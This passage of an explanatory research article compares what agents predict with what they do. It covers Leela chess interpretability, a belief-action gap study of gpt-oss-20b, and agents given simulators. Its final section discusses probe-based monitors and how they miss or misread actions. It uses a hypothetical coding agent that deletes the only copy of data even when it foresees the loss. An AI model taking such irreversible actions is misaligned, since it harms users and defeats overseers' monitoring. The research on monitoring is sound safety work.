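| The agent could make it, but doesn't unless asked | No | There is nothing to change |
| The agent makes it, but it has no influence on the choice | Yes | No |
| It influences the choice, but something else outweighs it | Yes | Yes, though the agent may still pick the same action |

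A prediction is represented if it is present in the agent's activations, and used if it also influences the agent's choice. As the last row shows, an agent can use a prediction and still act against it.

### Solutions that appear and disappear

The chess network Leela sometimes gives the highest probability to a puzzle's winning move in its middle layers, but to a different move in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues found this with the logit lens, a technique that shows what the network's output would be if its computation stopped early. Leela's output stage normally turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. To read an earlier layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept those layers' rescaling steps, and ran the output stage on the result.

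The lens has no trained parts of its own, so unlike a probe, it can't learn to solve the puzzle. But the output stage was trained only on the last layer's output, so a reading from an earlier layer may not be a preference in any strong sense.

In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a rook on g4. The probability of this move is above 61% at every layer from 4 to 13, peaking at 88% at layer 10, but it falls to 12% in the final output. Two rook moves that sacrifice nothing rank higher, at 40% and 23%. The chess engine Stockfish rates the sacrifice as winning and both alternatives as roughly level.

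Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela ranks the correct first move highest at some intermediate layer but not in its output. Using similar filters, they found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. In all 8,648, Leela would probably complete the solution if given the first move, since it assigns each later winning move a probability above 50%.

The tests that revealed look-ahead in solved puzzles give similar results here. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, patching the square where the third move lands had a larger effect than 95% of patches to a random square. To test whether information about the third move helps rank the correct move first, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They cut the link in attention head L12H12 that carries information from the third move to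 the first. The correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut another strong link in the same head. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other paths. Even so, many of the puzzles could have a less interesting explanation. Leela's earlier layers tend to favour captures and checks, and 98.3% of the dropped solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so some of them may be the top choice midway through the network just because they look forceful.

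### Does Leela foresee the win?

In 97.0% of the dropped-solution puzzles, Leela's value output gives a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela plays. It sounds as if Leela knows it is making a mistake. But these forecasts come from playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position. When Leela chooses, it has only the original position, and its forecast there is much worse. These are the forecasts for the rook puzzle:

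| Position Leela receives | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle, before any move | 4.5% | 23.1% | 72.4% |
| After the winning sacrifice | 97.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After the move Leela prefers | 0.8% | 25.6% | 73.6% |

Across all 8,648 puzzles, Leela's average predicted chance of winning is 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after the correct one. The 97% therefore shows that Leela identifies the better position once it is on the board, but not that Leela predicted it beforehand. Sandmann and colleagues agree that the two outputs don't contradict each other.

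The low forecast looks like an on-policy prediction, one that accounts for Leela probably missing the win. Averaging the forecasts after every legal move, weighted by the probability Leela assigns to each, gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% forecast.

So in many of these puzzles, Leela represents a later move in the winning line, but there is no comparable evidence that it represents the win.

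### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play pushes the solution down in the last layers. Such a preference would help in ordinary games but mislead Leela in the rare position that needs a sacrifice. Of the dropped solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela plays a quiet move instead.

To measure the preference, they used hand-written scores from an old version of Stockfish, such as a score for the threats a player faces. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a score:

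Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) · Δ*c*(*m*),

where *p*(*m*) is the layer's probability for move *m*, and Δ*c*(*m*) is how much the move improves the score. A layer that gives 70% to a move worth +20 and 30% to a move worth −10 has an average of +11. In the late layers, the averages shift towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from making threats.

They then used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that most increases Leela's preference for reducing threats. When they shifted the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction by half their typical size, Leela solved 71.7% of the dropped-solution puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

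Some of the 71.7% probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the push made Leela bolder in general. Nearly all of these puzzles call for a forceful move, so anything that makes Leela bolder should solve many of them, whether or not caution was the original problem. The same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

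Two other results favour the original explanation. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the gain for the correct move appeared only in the final layer. If the push had simply biased Leela towards sacrifices, more of the gain should have appeared earlier. They also checked whether the safety scores work only because they pick out captures, checks and sacrifices. Scores that pick out such moves tend to steer better, but three of the four safety scores steer better than that tendency predicts.

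Training did not favor the safe move either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela learns to imitate, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Removing the last layer would be a poor remedy, because that layer adds about 600 points to Leela's rating.

The last row of the opening table best fits many of these puzzles. Look-ahead raises the probability of the correct move, but something late in the network outweighs this effect. "Safe play" is a reasonable name for that influence, but nobody has traced how the network implements it.

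### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues looked for a similar conflict in gpt-oss-20b, the language model that had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small grid. Their belief-action gap measures how much worse the agent's move is than the best move available, judged by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. It has three ingredients:

- Probes estimate the agent's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each state it might be in. A state consists of the agent's location, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open.
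- A model fitted to the agent's choices assigns a value to each state, so that the agent tends to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value.
- The rules of the grid determine where each move leads.

The gap is the average value of the best single move minus the average value of the move the agent made, with both averages weighted by the decoded belief. Suppose the probes give a 75% chance that the agent is in cell X and a 25% chance that it is in cell Y, and only two moves are worth considering:

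| Move | Value if in X | Value if in Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75. An agent that knew its cell could average 3.5 by going up in X and right in Y. Okcu and colleagues count the extra 0.5 (3.5 − 3) separately, as the value of knowing the state.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the decoded location became less precise after reasoning: on states not used to train the probe, accuracy at identifying the right cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, compared with 2.6% for guessing among the 39 open cells. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can align actions with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

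The fall in the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the belief in the example changes to 50% for each cell, moving up averages 2 and moving right averages 1.5. The agent still moves right, but the gap falls to 0.5 and the value of knowing the state rises to 1. In the experiment, the decoded belief also became vaguer, the gap fell, and the value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

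The fitted values are also rough, predicting 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four moves to choose from. If they misdescribe the agent's goals, the gap will be large even when the agent follows those goals exactly. The location may have become harder to read only at the position probed, since the probe reads the end of the prompt before reasoning and the end of the reasoning afterwards.

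The probes decode only the present state, so the experimenters work out the result of each move from the rules. If the model mispredicted a move's result, the error would count as a gap between belief and action. The experimenters did ask the model in words what its moves would do, such as whether one would hit a wall, but again in separate runs.

The model's answers about the present state explain little of its behaviour. Its preferred move changed 682 times during the reasoning that Okcu and colleagues followed most closely. Only 14 of these changes coincided with any of its six answers about the grid becoming right or wrong.

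### Why text moved the action and edits mostly didn't

The reasoning text had much more influence. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from a decision that had ended in a different move, the model gave that move a probability of 60–67% and its original move 13–17%. Even adding one sentence saying that the correct move was the model's second choice usually changed its preference. It always did when the model's eventual move had a probability below 70%, and it did in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

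Editing the activations had far less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the full activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens at one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

One likely reason is that transplanted text changes the computation at every layer, and the model can use all of it when choosing a move. An edit at one layer covers at most 12 tokens and leaves in place the rest of the reasoning, which still supports the original move. The site may also have been a poor place to change the move, because the experimenters chose it for how well a probe could read how decided the model was, not which move it had decided on. Okcu and colleagues accept that other edits might work.

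A correct written calculation also doesn't guarantee the matching choice. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a test in which a language model works out a score for each of three options and then picks one. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct got the scores right on 13.7% of steps. On those steps it picked the best option 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

### Agents with a simulator

If inaccurate predictions were the agent's only problem, an accurate simulator should fix it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a simulator that exactly copied the environment. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. At each turn, the agent could act immediately or first try an action in the simulator. The table shows results for five of the nine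 models, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Runs with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Forcing the models to simulate before acting lowered success further. Qian and colleagues found that agents often went in loops, kept replanning without progress, or misread the simulated result.

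The set-up may account for some of the harm. In the published procedure, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates every move has fewer real moves left. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, but agents may also simulate more when a task is going badly.

Training seems to help agents learn when to simulate and how to use the result. *WM-R1* (2026) trained agents that operate graphical interfaces and can consult a learned world model. Early in training, the agents called the world model about four times per run, often to check obvious actions. By the end, they called it about 1.8 times, mostly for unclear actions, and earned more reward. A model trained in *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) ran simulations on 42.5% of its test examples and could reject misleading results. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) still lists both skills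 as open problems.

Leela's search program doesn't face these problems, because a fixed procedure determines which moves to try and how their results are weighed. Leela with search plays the correct first move in 53.7% of the dropped-solution puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 99.1% when allowed 2,048.

### What a monitor can infer

A prediction decoded from an agent may not show what the agent will do. In the dropped-solution puzzles, a probe can often read the third move of the winning line, but a monitor that used this to forecast that Leela would start that line would be wrong every time. Observers also can't always infer the prediction from the action. Someone who saw only Leela's safe move would assume that the sacrifice had never been a candidate.

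The mismatch can be worst in an agent that uses its predictions well. Suppose a coding agent considers deleting the only copy of some data on 100 occasions. It foresees the loss on 90 of them. It holds back on 81 of those and deletes the data on the other 9. On the remaining 10 occasions, it foresees nothing and deletes the data. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever it decodes a predicted loss would raise 90 alarms, 81 of them false because the agent heeded its prediction. It would also miss 10 of the 19 deletions.

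A better monitor would run the probe after the agent writes the command but before the agent runs it. The command shows what the agent is about to do, so the probe only has to supply the predicted consequence. In the example, this monitor would raise nine alarms, all justified. It would still miss the 10 deletions whose consequences the agent did not foresee.

To catch losses that the agent fails to predict, the monitor could borrow from Leela's search by running the command in a copy of the environment and having a model judge the result. Leela's forecasts improve greatly after a move is made, and an agent might likewise recognise a loss once it sees the command's result.
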